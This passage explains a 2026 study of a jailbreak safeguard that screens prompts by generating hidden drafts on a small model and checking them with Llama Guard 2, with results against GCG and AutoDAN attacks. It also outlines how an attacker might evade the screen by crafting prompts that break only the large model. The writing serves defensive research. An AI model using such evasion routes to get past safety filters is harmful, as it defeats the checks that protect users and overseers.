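A defender can also use transfer to detect attacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, from May 2026, describes a system that tries each prompt on a very small model before the prompt reaches the large one. The small model writes 20 draft answers, which users don't see. Meta's Llama Guard 2 filter then checks each draft together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe, the system refuses the prompt.

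A jailbreak doesn't have to work on the small model every time for the system to catch it. If each draft had an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, at least four of the 20 would be unsafe 89% of the time. If a harmless prompt had a 1% chance per draft, it would reach four only about 0.004% of the time. (Real drafts from the same prompt are probably not independent, so these figures are only a guide.)

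The researchers tested the system on attacks against versions of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 with at least 70 billion parameters, and against a version of Phi-3. The draft models had about 130 million parameters. On average, the best version of the system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than Llama Guard 2 did when given only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG, which adds mostly meaningless text to a request, but less than 8% for AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts. All versions handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, and the drafts added only 0.59% to the response time for those prompts.

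The system also missed 17.38% fewer jailbreaks on average than a filter that reads the large model's finished answer, and on Llama 3 it detected them in 97.07% less time. The reduction in missed jailbreaks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.65%, so the system must have missed more than the other filter in at least one comparison. The time saving would be smaller compared with filters like Anthropic's, which can stop an answer partway through.

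The attacks in these tests targeted only the large model. An attacker who knew about the drafts could look for a prompt that breaks the large model but gets harmless answers from the small one, though the researchers argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into tokens differently. The harmless prompts in the tests were ordinary requests for writing, reasoning and general knowledge, so the 98% figure doesn't show how the system would treat legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

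It is also unclear how much the method depends on shared weaknesses. One of the two draft models, OPT-125M, is a base model with no safety training. Its drafts may be unsafe simply because it detects the harmful request behind the disguise and continues it. If so, this kind of screening could still work even if companies' large models no longer shared any weaknesses.
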